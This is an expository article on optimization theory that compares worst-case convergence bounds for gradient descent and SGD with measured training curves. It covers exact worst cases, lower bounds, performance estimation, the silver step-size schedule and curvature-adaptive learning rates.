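# Worst-case convergence bounds and measured training curves: why training often beats the proven rates, and what that means for choosing learning rates

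## What a convergence bound promises and how a training curve is compared with it

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make small a loss function that measures how badly the model fits its data. Nearly all training uses some form of gradient descent, which Cauchy described in 1847. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short distance in the direction in which the loss falls most steeply. The learning rate, which optimization papers call the step size, scales each move. Practitioners usually vary it during training according to a learning-rate schedule.

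A convergence bound is a proved upper limit on how far an optimization method can still be from its goal after T steps, and it holds for every problem in a stated class. A training curve plots the loss of one model on one dataset against the number of steps. Training curves often run far below the bounds, and large neural networks train well even though they violate the assumptions behind most of the theorems. Researchers disagree about why. The disagreement matters in practice because textbooks derive recommended learning rates from the bounds, and a rate chosen to protect against the worst problem in a class may work poorly on the problem at hand.

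### Gradient descent and the usual assumptions

Write f(x) for the loss at weights x, and x* for weights at which the loss takes its lowest value f*. The difference f(x) − f* is the excess loss. Gradient descent updates the weights by

x_{t+1} = x_t − η ∇f(x_t),

where η is the learning rate and the gradient ∇f(x) collects the partial derivatives of the loss. In machine learning f is an average over many training examples, so the full gradient is expensive. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient on one randomly drawn example, or on a small batch. That gradient is correct on average, and its scatter around the average is the gradient noise. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, measure the noise at a solution, where the full gradient is zero but the gradients of single examples usually are not.

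The theorems need assumptions about the shape of f, and three of them recur.

- Convexity: the straight line between two points on the graph never runs below the graph. For a differentiable function this amounts to f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) for all x and y. A convex function has no false valleys, since every point with zero gradient is a global minimum.
- Strong convexity with constant μ: the same inequality holds with an extra term (μ/2)‖y − x‖² on the right. The function then curves upward at least as much as a parabola of curvature μ.
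- Smoothness with constant L: ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. The gradient never changes by more than L per unit of distance, anywhere in the space.

For a twice-differentiable function, convexity, strong convexity and smoothness can all be stated as bounds on the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. These eigenvalues, together called the spectrum, are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Convexity means that none is negative, strong convexity that none is below μ, and smoothness that none exceeds L in absolute value. The largest eigenvalue at the current weights is called the sharpness. It changes during training, whereas L is a fixed bound over the whole space.

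Nearly every bound also includes the constants D, the distance from the starting weights to a solution, and G, an upper limit on the size of the stochastic gradients. A problem class is the set of all objectives that satisfy a theorem's assumptions, for example all convex functions with smoothness constant L.

### The standard guarantees

| Assumptions on f | Method | Quantity that the theorem limits | Limit after T steps |
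|---|---|---|---|
| convex, L-smooth | gradient descent, η = 1/L | excess loss of the final weights | L·D²/(2T) |
| μ-strongly convex, L-smooth | gradient descent, η = 1/L | excess loss of the final weights | (1 − μ/L)^T · (f(x₀) − f*) |
| convex, stochastic gradients no larger than G | SGD, η = D/(G√T) | expected excess loss of the averaged weights | D·G/√T |
| L-smooth, bounded below, not convex | gradient descent, η = 1/L | smallest squared gradient met along the way | 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/T |

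A bound's rate is how it shrinks with T, ignoring constants. At the rate 1/T, halving the guaranteed error takes twice as many steps, and at 1/√T it takes four times as many. The strongly convex bound shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. This is called linear convergence because the bound is a straight line on a logarithmic loss axis.

The proof of the first bound is short, and it shows where slack can enter. Smoothness implies that a step with η = 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(x_t)‖²/(2L). Convexity implies that the excess loss at x_t is at most ∇f(x_t)·(x_t − x*). Together, after some algebra, these two facts give

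f(x_{t+1}) − f* ≤ (L/2)(‖x_t − x*‖² − ‖x_{t+1} − x*‖²).

Summing this inequality over T steps cancels the intermediate distances, so the excess losses add up to at most L·D²/2. Since the loss never rises, the final excess loss is no larger than the average, which is at most L·D²/(2T). Each of these inequalities is exact for some functions and loose for others, and several may be loose at once in a given training problem.

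For SGD, Garrigos and Gower prove that a constant learning rate η gives an expected excess loss of at most D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2. The first term reflects the distance still to cover and shrinks as the learning rate grows. The second reflects the size of the stochastic gradients and grows with the learning rate. Setting η = D/(G√T) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of DG/√T. This requires the planned number of steps T, called the horizon, as well as D and G, which nobody knows in advance. A wrong guess increases the bound only modestly. A learning rate too high or too low by a factor c multiplies it by (c + 1/c)/2, which is 1.25 for a factor of two and about 5 for a factor of ten.

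Without convexity the guarantee is weaker. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, explains that gradient descent moves downhill without regard to the global structure of the loss, so one can only hope to reach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. This might be a poor local minimum or a saddle. For SGD on smooth non-convex functions the corresponding theorem, again on the smallest expected squared gradient, has the slower rate 1/√T. The strongly convex bound on the loss still holds for non-convex functions if f(x) − f* ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2μ) everywhere (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition). For example, t² + 3 sin²t is not convex, but gradient descent still converges to its minimum at a linear rate.

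Adding assumptions can thus improve the guarantee for the same algorithm. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) shows this for gradient descent, first with smoothness and then with strong convexity. The algorithm follows the same path on a given function under every theorem, but each added assumption excludes harder functions from the class, so the worst-case bound for the rest can be lower.

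### A bound is an envelope

The worst case is the problem in the class on which the method does worst after T steps. Lecture slides hosted by EURO (2026), the association of European operational research societies, treat finding it as an optimization task, in which the number of steps and the constants μ and L are fixed and the goal is to find the function and starting point that leave gradient descent with the largest error. The worst-case function for 10 steps generally differs from the one for 1,000.

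The worst-case loss over a family of problems can fall only as 1/T even when the loss on each problem falls geometrically. One example is gradient descent on f(x) = ½λx², where λ can be any number between 0 and 1, so that L = 1 is valid for the whole family. With a learning rate of 1, each step multiplies x by 1 − λ, so starting from x = 1, the loss after T steps is ½λ(1 − λ)^{2T}. For any fixed λ, this falls geometrically, which in the long run is much faster than 1/T. But the λ that gives the largest loss after T steps is 1/(2T + 1), which is 1/21 after 10 steps and 1/201 after 100. The loss at that λ is roughly 1/(4eT), or 0.09/T. Each problem is close to the worst case only around one value of T, after which its loss falls well below 0.09/T.

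So the rate in a worst-case theorem can be one that no single problem in the class exhibits. The theorem bounds the error over the whole class and does not predict the curve for any one problem. Slides from ELLIIT (2026), a Swedish research network, show the errors on individual problems at various heights, with an exact certificate at the level of the largest error and the usual upper bound somewhat higher.

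An upper bound limits how badly the method can do on any problem in the class. A lower bound comes from a particular problem in the class and shows how badly the method can actually do, which limits how far the upper bound can be improved. When the two bounds are equal, the analysis is exactly tight, as it now is for several standard settings. The software package PEPit searches for such pairs numerically. In its *numerical identification of worst-case examples*, PEPit computes an upper bound of 0.0555556 and constructs an example that reaches 0.0555546. A measured curve, by contrast, records how the method does on one problem from one starting point.

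A training curve contradicts a convergence bound only if it lies above an upper bound, which would show that an assumption fails or that someone used a wrong constant. A curve below an upper bound is consistent with the bound but hardly confirms it. A curve can also lie below a lower bound without contradicting it, because the lower bound concerns only the hardest problem in the class.

*Learning Optimization Algorithms with Average Case Convergence Rates* (Ochs, 2026) gives an example of how a worst-case bound does not account for which problems a user usually faces. A user with a least-squares problem, ½‖Ax − b‖², observes that it is smooth and convex, applies gradient descent with learning rate 1/L, and gets a guarantee of order 1/T. If A is diagonal in 99 percent of the user's problems, those problems can be solved directly with x_i = b_i/a_i, but the guarantee for the class of smooth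 convex problems is still of order 1/T.

### A two-variable example

The gap between bound and curve already appears in a problem small enough to solve by hand. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁² + 0.01·x₂²).

The lowest loss is 0, at the origin. The Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, so L = 1 and μ = 0.01. The run starts at (1, 1), where the loss is 0.505 and D² = 2, and uses the learning rate 1/L = 1.

The gradient is (x₁, 0.01·x₂). The first step takes x₁ from 1 to 0, where it stays, and every step multiplies x₂ by 0.99. After T steps the excess loss is therefore 0.005 × 0.99^{2T}. For T = 100 this is 0.005 × 0.134, or about 0.00067.

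The convex bound at T = 100 is L·D²/(2T) = 2/200 = 0.01. The strongly convex bound is 0.99^100 × 0.505, or about 0.185. The same calculation for other horizons gives this picture:

| Steps T | Actual excess loss | Convex bound | Strongly convex bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0049 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.0041 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.00067 | 0.01 | 0.185 |
| 1,000 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

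At 100 steps the strongly convex bound is about 276 times too high, even though its theorem has the stronger assumption and the faster rate. Two causes account for the whole factor. The larger one is how the bound treats the starting loss. The steep direction contributes 0.5 of the initial 0.505, and that part disappears in the first step. Only the 0.005 in the flat direction decays slowly, but the bound applies the slow decay to all 0.505, which makes it 101 times too high. The smaller cause is the decay rate. The bound reduces the loss by 1 percent per step, while the loss in the flat direction falls by 1.99 percent because it depends on the square of x₂. Over 100 steps this multiplies the gap by another 2.7. One of Garrigos and Gower's proofs for the distance to the solution also drops a square, when its last line replaces θ², the true shrinkage of the squared distance, with the larger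 number θ.

The convex bound is about 15 times too high, for other reasons. It ignores μ and depends on the starting distance instead of the starting loss. Half of D² comes from x₁, which converges in one step, and this accounts for a factor of 2. Another factor of 1.4 arises because the curvature is 0.01, while the hardest curvature for a horizon of 100 is 1/201. The remaining factor of about 5.5 is the gap between the bound and the loss on the hardest quadratic. Part of this gap is slack in the proof, which a tight analysis removes. The rest exists because the bound also covers convex functions that are not quadratic, some of which are harder.

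A bound with a faster rate can still be looser at the number of steps someone cares about. The strongly convex bound has the faster rate, but it stays above the convex one until about step 560, by which time the actual loss is below 10⁻⁷.

The ratio of the bound to the loss depends on the starting point as well as the function. If the same run starts at (0, 1), the strongly convex bound at 100 steps falls to 0.0018 while the loss remains 0.00067. The ratio drops from 276 to 2.7, although f, L, μ and the algorithm are unchanged.

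Weissmann proves that η = 2/(L + μ), here about 1.98, gives the best guaranteed contraction of the distance to the solution, and that no analysis can improve on this for quadratics. With η = 1.98, each coordinate shrinks by a factor of 0.980 per step (x₁ also changes sign every time), against 0.99 for the slower coordinate with η = 1. In this run, the distance shrinks exactly as fast as the bound guarantees. After 100 steps, both coordinates have size 0.135 and the excess loss is 0.0092, about 14 times higher than with η = 1. The rate with the better guarantee gives the worse loss because it speeds up the flat direction by slowing down the steep one, where this run has nearly all its loss. Starting from (0, 1) instead, η = 1.98 gives the lower loss, 0.00009 against 0.00067.

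The same thing happens with more than two variables. *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026* (2026), a conference tutorial from the University of British Columbia, gives the example of a quadratic with curvatures 100, 90, 10 and 1. A learning rate of 1.9/L does better over 100 steps than 2/(L + μ), because the run starts close to the minimum along the flattest direction. The worst-case choice protects against an unlucky start, but it can be considerably slower from a better one.

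### Four ways to beat a bound

People say that training "beats the theory" in at least four senses, and they call for different remedies.

One way a curve can beat its bound is by having a smaller constant. The curve then shrinks at the rate the bound predicts, or even more slowly, but from a much lower level. The example does this for its first 50 steps or so. Between steps 1 and 10 the convex bound falls tenfold and the actual loss by only a sixth, yet the curve lies 20 to 200 times below the bound. Overly pessimistic values of L, D or G have this effect. Such an error also changes the overall level of the learning rate that the theory recommends. If the true G is ten times smaller than the value in the formula, D/(G√T) is ten times too low.

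A training curve can also beat the bound by falling at a faster rate. On a plot with both axes logarithmic, 1/T is a straight line with slope −1, and a curve with a faster rate is steeper. In the example, the slope passes −1 near step 50 and reaches −2 near step 100. Because the slope keeps changing, measuring it over a short stretch can give nearly any rate. A claim of a faster rate therefore needs either measurements over a long range of T or a theorem for a smaller class of problems.

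Training can also succeed where no theorem applies, so there is no proven rate to beat. According to the UBC tutorial, the global constant L is infinite for neural networks, so the formula 1/L does not give a usable learning rate. Convexity fails too. *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) tests the inequality that convex proofs rely on by dividing the sum of ∇f(x_t)·(x_t − x*) over a run by the sum of the excess losses. For a convex function, this ratio is at least 1. If it is a positive number K below 1, the usual proof still works, but the bound is worse by a factor of 1/K. In the paper's runs of GPT-2, a language model, the ratio was negative, so the proof gives no bound, and a loose convex bound cannot explain why those runs succeeded.

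In the last sense, the plot shows a different quantity from the one the theorem bounds. This mismatch is the easiest to overlook, and it takes several forms.

Tran and colleagues note that the typical convex analysis of SGD bounds the average excess loss over the run, and the table above includes a bound for the averaged weights. Practitioners keep the last iterate, meaning the weights after the final step. In a single run of the two-variable example with η = 1 and T = 100, the average loss over the 100 points at which the method computes a gradient is 0.0072, the loss at the average of those points is 0.0021, and the loss at the last iterate is 0.00067. With noisy gradients and a constant learning rate, the last iterate can also be the worst of the three, and theorems about it need a suitable schedule, such as the linear decay analysed in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules* (2023).

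Neither distance to the solution nor gradient size reliably indicates the loss. The run with η = 1.98 from (1, 1) ends closer to the solution than the run with η = 1 (a squared distance of 0.037 against 0.134) but has the higher loss. At the point (0, 1), the squared gradient is only 0.0001 while the excess loss is 0.005, fifty times larger. The ratio would be larger in a flatter direction, and without something like the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, a small gradient does not bound the excess loss. A non-convex theorem on gradient size therefore cannot be compared directly with a loss curve.

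Convergence bounds apply to the function that the method minimizes. They do not address generalization, the performance on data that the model has not seen, which Weissmann separates from the training task. The distinction matters most when a model passes over the same examples many times. If each example is new, SGD works directly on the expected loss over the data distribution, and Garrigos and Gower point out that their SGD theorems extend to that case. Validation loss then estimates the quantity that the theorems bound.

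Finally, bounds on excess loss are stated relative to the minimum f*, which is usually unknown, while the plot shows only f. Tran and colleagues use the end point of an earlier run as a stand-in for x*, which is reasonable but can distort the measured rate. Suppose the loss is exactly 2 + 1/√T. It is 2.02 after 2,500 steps and 2.01 after 10,000, so the excess loss halves, as expected at a rate of 1/√T. If we take the minimum to be 2.005 instead of 2, the excess losses become 0.015 and 0.005, a fall by a factor of three. The apparent rate is then about T^(−0.8) instead of T^(−0.5), so an error of 0.005 in the estimated minimum makes the curve appear to beat the bound.

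## Why the standard bounds cannot be much improved for the problems they cover

Defenders of worst-case analysis argue that the proofs for the standard problem classes are already close to exact. On this view, a bound lies far above a measured curve because the class contains much harder problems than the user's. Wright (2025), in *Optimization in Theory and Practice*, similarly suggests that the assumptions may be far too conservative for most problems, or tight on only a small part of the region that the method crosses. For gradient descent on smooth convex functions, it is easy to check how close the proven bound is to the true worst case, which has an exact formula.

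### The exact worst case of gradient descent

With learning rate 1/L, the textbook proof shows that the excess loss after T steps is at most L·D²/(2T). *Performance of first-order methods for smooth convex minimization* (Drori and Teboulle, 2012) lowered this bound to L·D²/(4T + 2), roughly half. No proof can lower it further, because the excess loss on a simple function of one variable equals the bound.

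That function is a Huber function, which is quadratic near its minimum and a straight line further out. If δ is the point where the two parts meet, then

f(x) = ½Lx² for |x| ≤ δ, and f(x) = Lδ|x| − ½Lδ² for |x| > δ.

On the straight part the slope is Lδ, so a step with learning rate 1/L moves x by exactly δ. A run that starts at x = D reaches D − Tδ after T steps. If it is still on the straight part, its excess loss is

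Lδ(D − Tδ) − ½Lδ² = L(δD − (T + ½)δ²).

When δ is very small, the slope is so gentle that the initial loss is small, and when δ is large, the slope is steep and the method descends it quickly. The remaining loss is largest at δ = D/(2T + 1), where the slope is LD/(2T + 1). The run then covers slightly less than half the distance to the minimum and ends with an excess loss of exactly L·D²/(4T + 2).

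This function is ordinary. *Acceleration Methods* (2021) points out that gradient descent shows the 1/T behaviour on all functions that are nearly linear over large regions, and *On Averaging and Extrapolation for Gradient Descent* (2024) notes that the Huber function is often the worst case in smooth optimization.

For the two-variable example of the previous section, with D² = 2 and T = 100, the exact bound is 0.005 instead of the textbook 0.01. The actual loss was 0.00067, so the exact bound is still about seven times too high, and no proof that covers all smooth convex functions can lower it. The textbook bound is 5.5 times the loss on the hardest quadratic. A factor of 2 comes from slack in the proof, and the remaining factor of 2.7 arises because the Huber function is harder than any quadratic. Starting at a distance of 1 from the minimum, with L = 1, the loss after 100 steps is 0.0025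 on the Huber function and 0.0009 on the hardest quadratic.

The worst function depends on T, as it did for the quadratics in the previous section, here because δ depends on T. For L = D = 1, the quadratic part ends at 1/21 for a horizon of 10 steps, at 1/201 for 100 steps and at 1/2001 for 1,000 steps. The next table shows results for the 100-step function at other stopping times.

| Steps | Loss on the Huber function built for 100 steps | Largest possible loss over the whole class |
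|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0049 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.0047 | 0.0238 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 150 | 0.00125 | 0.00166 |
| 200 | 0.000012 | 0.00125 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.00124 |

The curve touches the worst-case line only at step 100. After 101 more steps, training on this function would reach the exact minimum.

### Why every single curve eventually beats 1/T

On any fixed smooth convex function that has a minimizer, the excess loss of gradient descent eventually falls faster than 1/T. *First-Order Algorithms Converge Faster than O(1/k) on Convex Problems* (Lee and Wright, 2018) proves this from two facts in the textbook proof: with learning rate 1/L, the excess loss never rises, and its sum over any number of steps is at most L·D²/2.

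Let Δ_T be the excess loss after T steps. Since the loss never rises, the excess loss at each of the last T/2 steps is at least Δ_T, so (T/2)·Δ_T is at most the sum of the excess losses after step T/2. The sum over all steps is finite, so the part beyond step T/2 shrinks to zero as T grows. Hence T·Δ_T also tends to zero, which means Δ_T falls faster than 1/T.

The losses can add up to at most L·D²/2, so the loss on a smooth convex function cannot equal the worst-case value L·D²/(4t + 2) at each of the first seven steps t. The first six losses would add up to 0.478·L·D², and the seventh would bring the sum to 0.511·L·D². The textbook argument discards this information when it bounds the final loss by the average of all the losses.

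Still, the result is little help in predicting how fast a given run will be. It doesn't limit how many steps can pass before the faster decline begins. On the Huber function built for a million steps, the loss only halves during the first million. The result also doesn't give a better power of T. Lee and Wright consider f(x) = x^p with an even exponent p above 2, where gradient descent reduces the loss at the rate T^(−p/(p−2)). That rate is T^(−2) for p = 4 but only T^(−1.01) for p = 202, so no fixed power faster than 1/T holds for all convex functions.

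Lee and Wright's theorem also requires that a minimizer exist. The function log(1 + e^(−x)), a model of classification with perfectly separable data, approaches zero without reaching it, so it has no minimizer, D is infinite, and gradient descent reduces the loss at a rate of only 1/T. Lee and Wright extend their theorem to learning rates below 2/L and to a randomized method that updates one weight at a time, because they can still bound the sum of the excess losses and each step still lowers the loss. Ordinary SGD with a constant learning rate has no such guarantee, because gradient noise can increase the loss.

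### Lower bounds for whole families of methods

The Huber function example shows a limit on only one algorithm, gradient descent. In the late 1970s Nemirovski and Yudin asked how well any first-order method could do. A first-order method learns about the loss only through its values and gradients at the points it visits. Gradient descent and momentum methods are both of this kind.

The lower bound uses a construction called a resisting oracle, which Liu and Ye (2026) explain in *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent*. The oracle answers each of the algorithm's queries with a loss value and a gradient, without fixing the whole function in advance. It chooses the remaining directions of the function so that the undiscovered part of the minimizer stays perpendicular to everything the algorithm has seen, while its earlier answers remain valid.

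Nesterov found a simpler version for methods that move only along combinations of past gradients. He used a quadratic whose weights form a chain, each coupled to its neighbours. A run that starts at zero can make at most one more weight nonzero per step, while the minimizer has nonzero values much further along the chain. As Drori and Teboulle quote the result, the excess loss after T steps is at least 3L·D²/(32(T + 1)²) when there are at least 2T + 1 weights. Neural networks usually meet this condition because they have far more weights than training steps.

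Nesterov also designed an accelerated method, which adds momentum to gradient descent and guarantees at most 2L·D²/(T + 1)². This upper bound had the same rate as the lower bound but was about 21 times larger. *Optimized first-order methods for smooth convex minimization* (2014) introduced a method that halved the upper bound. Liu and Ye report a later proof that this method has the best possible worst-case bound, including the constant, for this class of problems and this family of methods.

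For SGD the limit is statistical. Suppose the loss on the interval from −D to D is a line with slope either +εG or −εG, and each stochastic gradient is +G or −G, with probabilities that make its average equal the slope. Finding the minimum then amounts to telling which way a coin is biased. If ε = 1/√T, even the best rule for guessing the bias from T tosses is wrong about 16 percent of the time, and each wrong guess gives an excess loss of at least εGD. The expected excess loss on at least one of the two lines is therefore at least about 0.16·DG/√T, compared with the textbook guarantee of DG/√T. No choice of learning rates can avoid this, because T stochastic gradients don't contain enough information to identify the sign of the slope more reliably.

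*Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani et al., 2019) proves a matching limit for non-convex problems. As *Complexity Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Min-Max Optimization* (2021) restates it, a first-order method needs on the order of LΔσ²/ε⁴ stochastic gradients to reach a gradient of size ε, where Δ is the initial excess loss and σ² is the variance of the noise. Halving ε therefore takes sixteen times as many steps. This means no first-order method can guarantee that the squared gradient shrinks faster than 1/√T over T steps, and SGD already guarantees that rate.

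### Finding the worst function by computer

Drori and Teboulle obtained their exact bound by solving the optimization problem from the previous section, which searches for the worst function and starting point. They call this method performance estimation.

A search over all functions is infinite-dimensional, but a run of T steps only ever meets the function at T + 1 points. So the method replaces the function with a list containing those points and the minimizer, and for each of them the loss value f_i and the gradient g_i. If the list comes from a convex function with smoothness constant L, every pair of entries satisfies

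f_i ≥ f_j + g_j·(x_i − x_j) + ‖g_i − g_j‖²/(2L).

The computer then maximizes the final excess loss over all lists that obey these inequalities, follow the update rule and start within distance D of the minimizer. The problem depends on the vectors only through their inner products, so it can be written as a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves.

A list might obey the inequalities without belonging to any real function, in which case the answer would be too high. According to Liu and Ye, Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur showed that the pairwise conditions characterize exactly which lists a function in the class can produce. The solution of the program is therefore the true worst case, and the worst function can be constructed from its data. The dual of the program gives a proof, as a set of weights for adding up the inequalities. For gradient descent with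 learning rate 1/L, Drori and Teboulle used the weight i/(2T + 1 − i) for the inequality linking steps i − 1 and i, which is hard to guess by hand.

The method has since delivered exact answers to several questions about learning rates.

- For a constant learning rate h/L with h between 0 and 2, Drori and Teboulle conjectured on numerical evidence that the worst excess loss is ½L·D² times the larger of 1/(2Th + 1) and (1 − h)^(2T). The first term comes from a Huber function, on which short steps are too slow, and the second from the quadratic ½Lx², on which long steps overshoot. The two balance at h ≈ 1.97 for T = 100, and the best h approaches 2 as T grows. The guarantee at that point is nearly four times better than the textbook one.
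- *Exact worst-case convergence rates of gradient descent* (2024) covers all constant learning rates on convex and non-convex functions. For the longest steps, the same quadratic is the worst function in every class it considers.
- Exact line search picks, at every step, the learning rate that lowers the loss most. de Klerk, Glineur and Taylor (2016), in *On the worst-case complexity of the gradient method with exact line search*, computed its exact worst case on strongly convex functions, which a quadratic attains. Liu and Ye note that the number of steps it needs is still proportional to L/μ, as with a constant learning rate.
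- Vernimmen and Glineur (2025), in *Worst-case convergence analysis of relatively inexact gradient descent on smooth convex functions*, let each gradient carry an error of up to a fixed fraction of its size. They found the exact worst case after one step and computable upper and lower bounds for several.

### Long steps and the silver schedule

These results undermine the textbook learning rate of 1/L, which gives the best guarantee for a single step but which textbooks use at every step. Altschuler and Parrilo (2026) explain in *Stepsize Hedging* why repeating it is not optimal. Short steps do badly on flat functions and long steps on steep ones, but a convex function's curvature cannot change arbitrarily from step to step, so the function cannot be bad for each step in turn. A schedule that mixes short and long steps can exploit this.

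Their smallest example concerns functions with μ = 1 and L = 4. The best constant learning rate, 2/5, guarantees that each step multiplies the distance to the solution by at most 0.6, so at most 36 percent of it remains after two steps. Alternating between 1/3 and 1/2 leaves at most 33 percent. The gain is small, but it grows with the number of steps planned together. Young worked out the best schedule for quadratics in 1953. His learning rates are the reciprocals of the roots of a Chebyshev polynomial, and they can make gradient descent diverge on other convex functions. Altschuler's 2018 thesis was the first to prove that a schedule can improve on a constant learning rate for those functions. Grimmer later proved bounds with better constants for schedules of up to 127 steps, by rounding numerical results found by computer into exact proofs.

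Altschuler and Parrilo then improved the rate itself with their silver schedule, named after the silver ratio ρ = 1 + √2. The schedule joins two copies of a shorter version of itself with a longer step in between:

√2, 2, √2, 3.4, √2, 2, √2, 6.8, …, each divided by L.

In the 63-step version, 32 of the steps are √2/L and the middle one is about 35/L, far beyond the 2/L at which a constant learning rate stops converging. On the steep quadratic ½Lx², the middle step alone makes the error 34 times larger, but the whole schedule shrinks it by a factor of 198. The loss can therefore rise sharply during the schedule, and the guarantee applies only to the last iterate. When T + 1 is a power of two, the excess loss is at most L·D²/(2T^1.27), where 1.27 is log₂(1 + √2) rounded.

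The following table gives the guarantees for two horizons, in units of L·D².

| Method | 63 steps | 1,023 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 1/L, textbook bound | 0.0079 | 0.00049 |
| Learning rate 1/L, exact worst case | 0.0039 | 0.00024 |
| Best constant learning rate, by the conjectured formula | 0.0020 | 0.00012 |
| Silver schedule | 0.0026 | 0.000074 |
| Nesterov's accelerated method | 0.00049 | 0.0000019 |
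| Lower bound for all first-order methods | 0.000023 | 0.000000089 |

By these formulas, the silver schedule does not overtake a well-chosen constant learning rate until between 127 and 255 steps. Momentum helps much more at both step counts.

Whether a better schedule could match momentum's rate remained open until 2026, when a series of papers raised the lower bound for schedules fixed in advance. *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent* (Jeong and Hong, November 2026) completed the series by proving that for every such schedule, including those with negative learning rates, there is a smooth convex function on which the excess loss is at least a constant times L·D²/T^1.27. The main part of the proof limits how often a schedule can take long steps. If a schedule is guaranteed to bring the weights closer to the solution on every strongly convex function with a given μ, the share of its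 steps longer than A/L is at most a constant times A^(−0.79), for A up to L/μ. Longer steps therefore have to be rarer, as they are in the silver schedule.

Strongly convex problems follow the same pattern. If κ = L/μ is the condition number, the number of steps needed to reach a fixed accuracy grows like κ with a constant learning rate, κ^0.79 with the silver schedule and √κ with momentum. *Accelerated Concatenation of Stepsize Schedules for Smooth Strongly Convex Gradient Descent* (2026) builds schedules for these problems by joining shorter ones, and recovers the silver schedule whenever the length is a power of two.

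Two restrictions limit the use of such schedules in training. The exponent 1.27 requires a horizon fixed in advance. For a single infinite schedule that must do well at every stopping time, Jeong and Hong report that the best exponent is about 1.12. The results also assume exact gradients. With noisy gradients, choosing a schedule is more delicate, according to *Generalization of Silver Stepsize Schedule to Stochastic Optimization* (2025), because the schedule must speed up convergence while keeping the variance from accumulating. *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Method Using Large Stepsize for Smooth Strongly Convex Minimization* (2026) addresses this with a schedule that takes its silver steps first and then switches to short steps, which eventually decrease.

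In his UBC tutorial, Mark Schmidt calls the silver and long-step schedules "impressive theory" but says they "don't work great in practice" because they ignore the curvature at the current weights and the direction of the current gradient. Every step in the silver schedule is a multiple of 1/L, with the same global L throughout. If the function is ten times flatter where the run takes place, all 63 steps are ten times shorter than they could be, and the balance between long and short steps protects against functions that don't arise in the run. Schmidt offers this as a judgement from experience, without a benchmark on neural networks. He also sees a resemblance between the silver and Chebyshev schedules and the original cosine annealing, a popular schedule in which the learning rate repeatedly falls along a cosine curve and jumps back up.

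## The view that real problems are locally flatter and less noisy than the bounds assume

The silver schedule depends on the largest curvature anywhere in the space, and the guarantees for SGD depend on the largest stochastic gradient anywhere, including at weights a run never visits. Mark Schmidt and Curtis Fox of the University of British Columbia, Aaron Mishkin of Stanford, Sharan Vaswani of Simon Fraser University and others attribute much of the gap between bounds and training curves to these worst-case values. They argue that a run mostly passes through regions where the loss is flatter and the gradients less noisy, so it can take longer steps than the theorems recommend.

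### Three loose steps in the usual proof

The usual proofs for smooth functions apply one inequality, the descent lemma, over and over. For a step of gradient descent from x, it is

f(x − η∇f(x)) ≤ f(x) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(x)‖².

The right side is smallest at η = 1/L, which gives the textbook learning rate. The UBC tutorial identifies three places where this argument is loose.

The lemma uses the global L, although only the curvature between x and the next point affects the step. The function log(1 + e^(−x)) from the previous section shows how much this can slow convergence. Its curvature is ¼ at x = 0 and shrinks roughly like e^(−x) as x increases. Starting from x = 0 with η = 1/L = 4, gradient descent reaches a loss of 0.022 after 10 steps, and from then on the loss falls roughly like 1/(4T). If the learning rate at each step is instead the inverse of the curvature at the current x, the loss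 after 10 steps is 0.000014 and every further step divides it by about 2.7, which is a linear rate instead of a 1/T rate.

The lemma also covers the case where the gradient points in the direction of highest curvature, which it usually doesn't. The curvature along a gradient g is gᵀHg/gᵀg, where H is the Hessian. This is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared size of the gradient along each eigenvector. In the two-variable example with curvatures 1 and 0.01, the gradient lies entirely in the flat direction after the first step with η = 1, and a learning rate of 100 would then reach the minimum in one more step. The sharpness is 1 everywhere in this example, so a rule based on sharpness alone would not choose this larger rate.

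Finally, the proof uses the learning rate that is best for a single step and repeats it. If the same run from (1, 1) instead starts with a learning rate of 100, the first step takes x₂ to 0 but moves x₁ from 1 to −99, and the loss rises from 0.505 to about 4,900. A second step with η = 1 then reaches the minimum exactly. An analysis that requires progress at every step would rule out this schedule.

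Schmidt sorts learning-rate rules into four levels according to how much of this looseness they remove.

| Level | What determines the learning rate | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The global L, one step at a time | 1/L; AdaGrad-Norm, which divides a constant by the root of the summed squared gradients so far |
| 2 | The sharpness at the current weights, or several steps planned with the global L | Warmup; the silver schedule |
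| 3 | The curvature together with the current gradient's size and direction | Exact line search; AdGD, which estimates curvature from the last change in the gradient |
| 4 | The loss at the end of the whole run | Warmup-stable-decay (WSD), which rises briefly, stays constant and decays at the end; trying many settings and keeping the best |

He places most theory at Level 1 and practice at Level 4. Practitioners mostly reach Level 4 by training several times with different base learning rates and keeping the run with the lowest final loss. This search automatically takes advantage of flat regions and favourable gradient directions. A schedule derived at Level 1 can therefore do much better after tuning than with its theoretical constants, though the tuning takes a lot of compute.

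### Curvature along the path

A bound can use the curvature that a run actually meets. Mishkin, Khaled and colleagues (2024), in *Directional Smoothness and Gradient Methods*, define a directional smoothness function as any M(x, y) for which

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + ½M(x, y)‖y − x‖².

The constant L always qualifies for an L-smooth function. A tighter choice is the largest average curvature between x and any point on the line from x to y. Write M_t for the value on step t. If f is convex and each learning rate equals 1/M_t, the excess loss at a weighted average of the weights is at most

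D² / (2 Σ 1/M_t).

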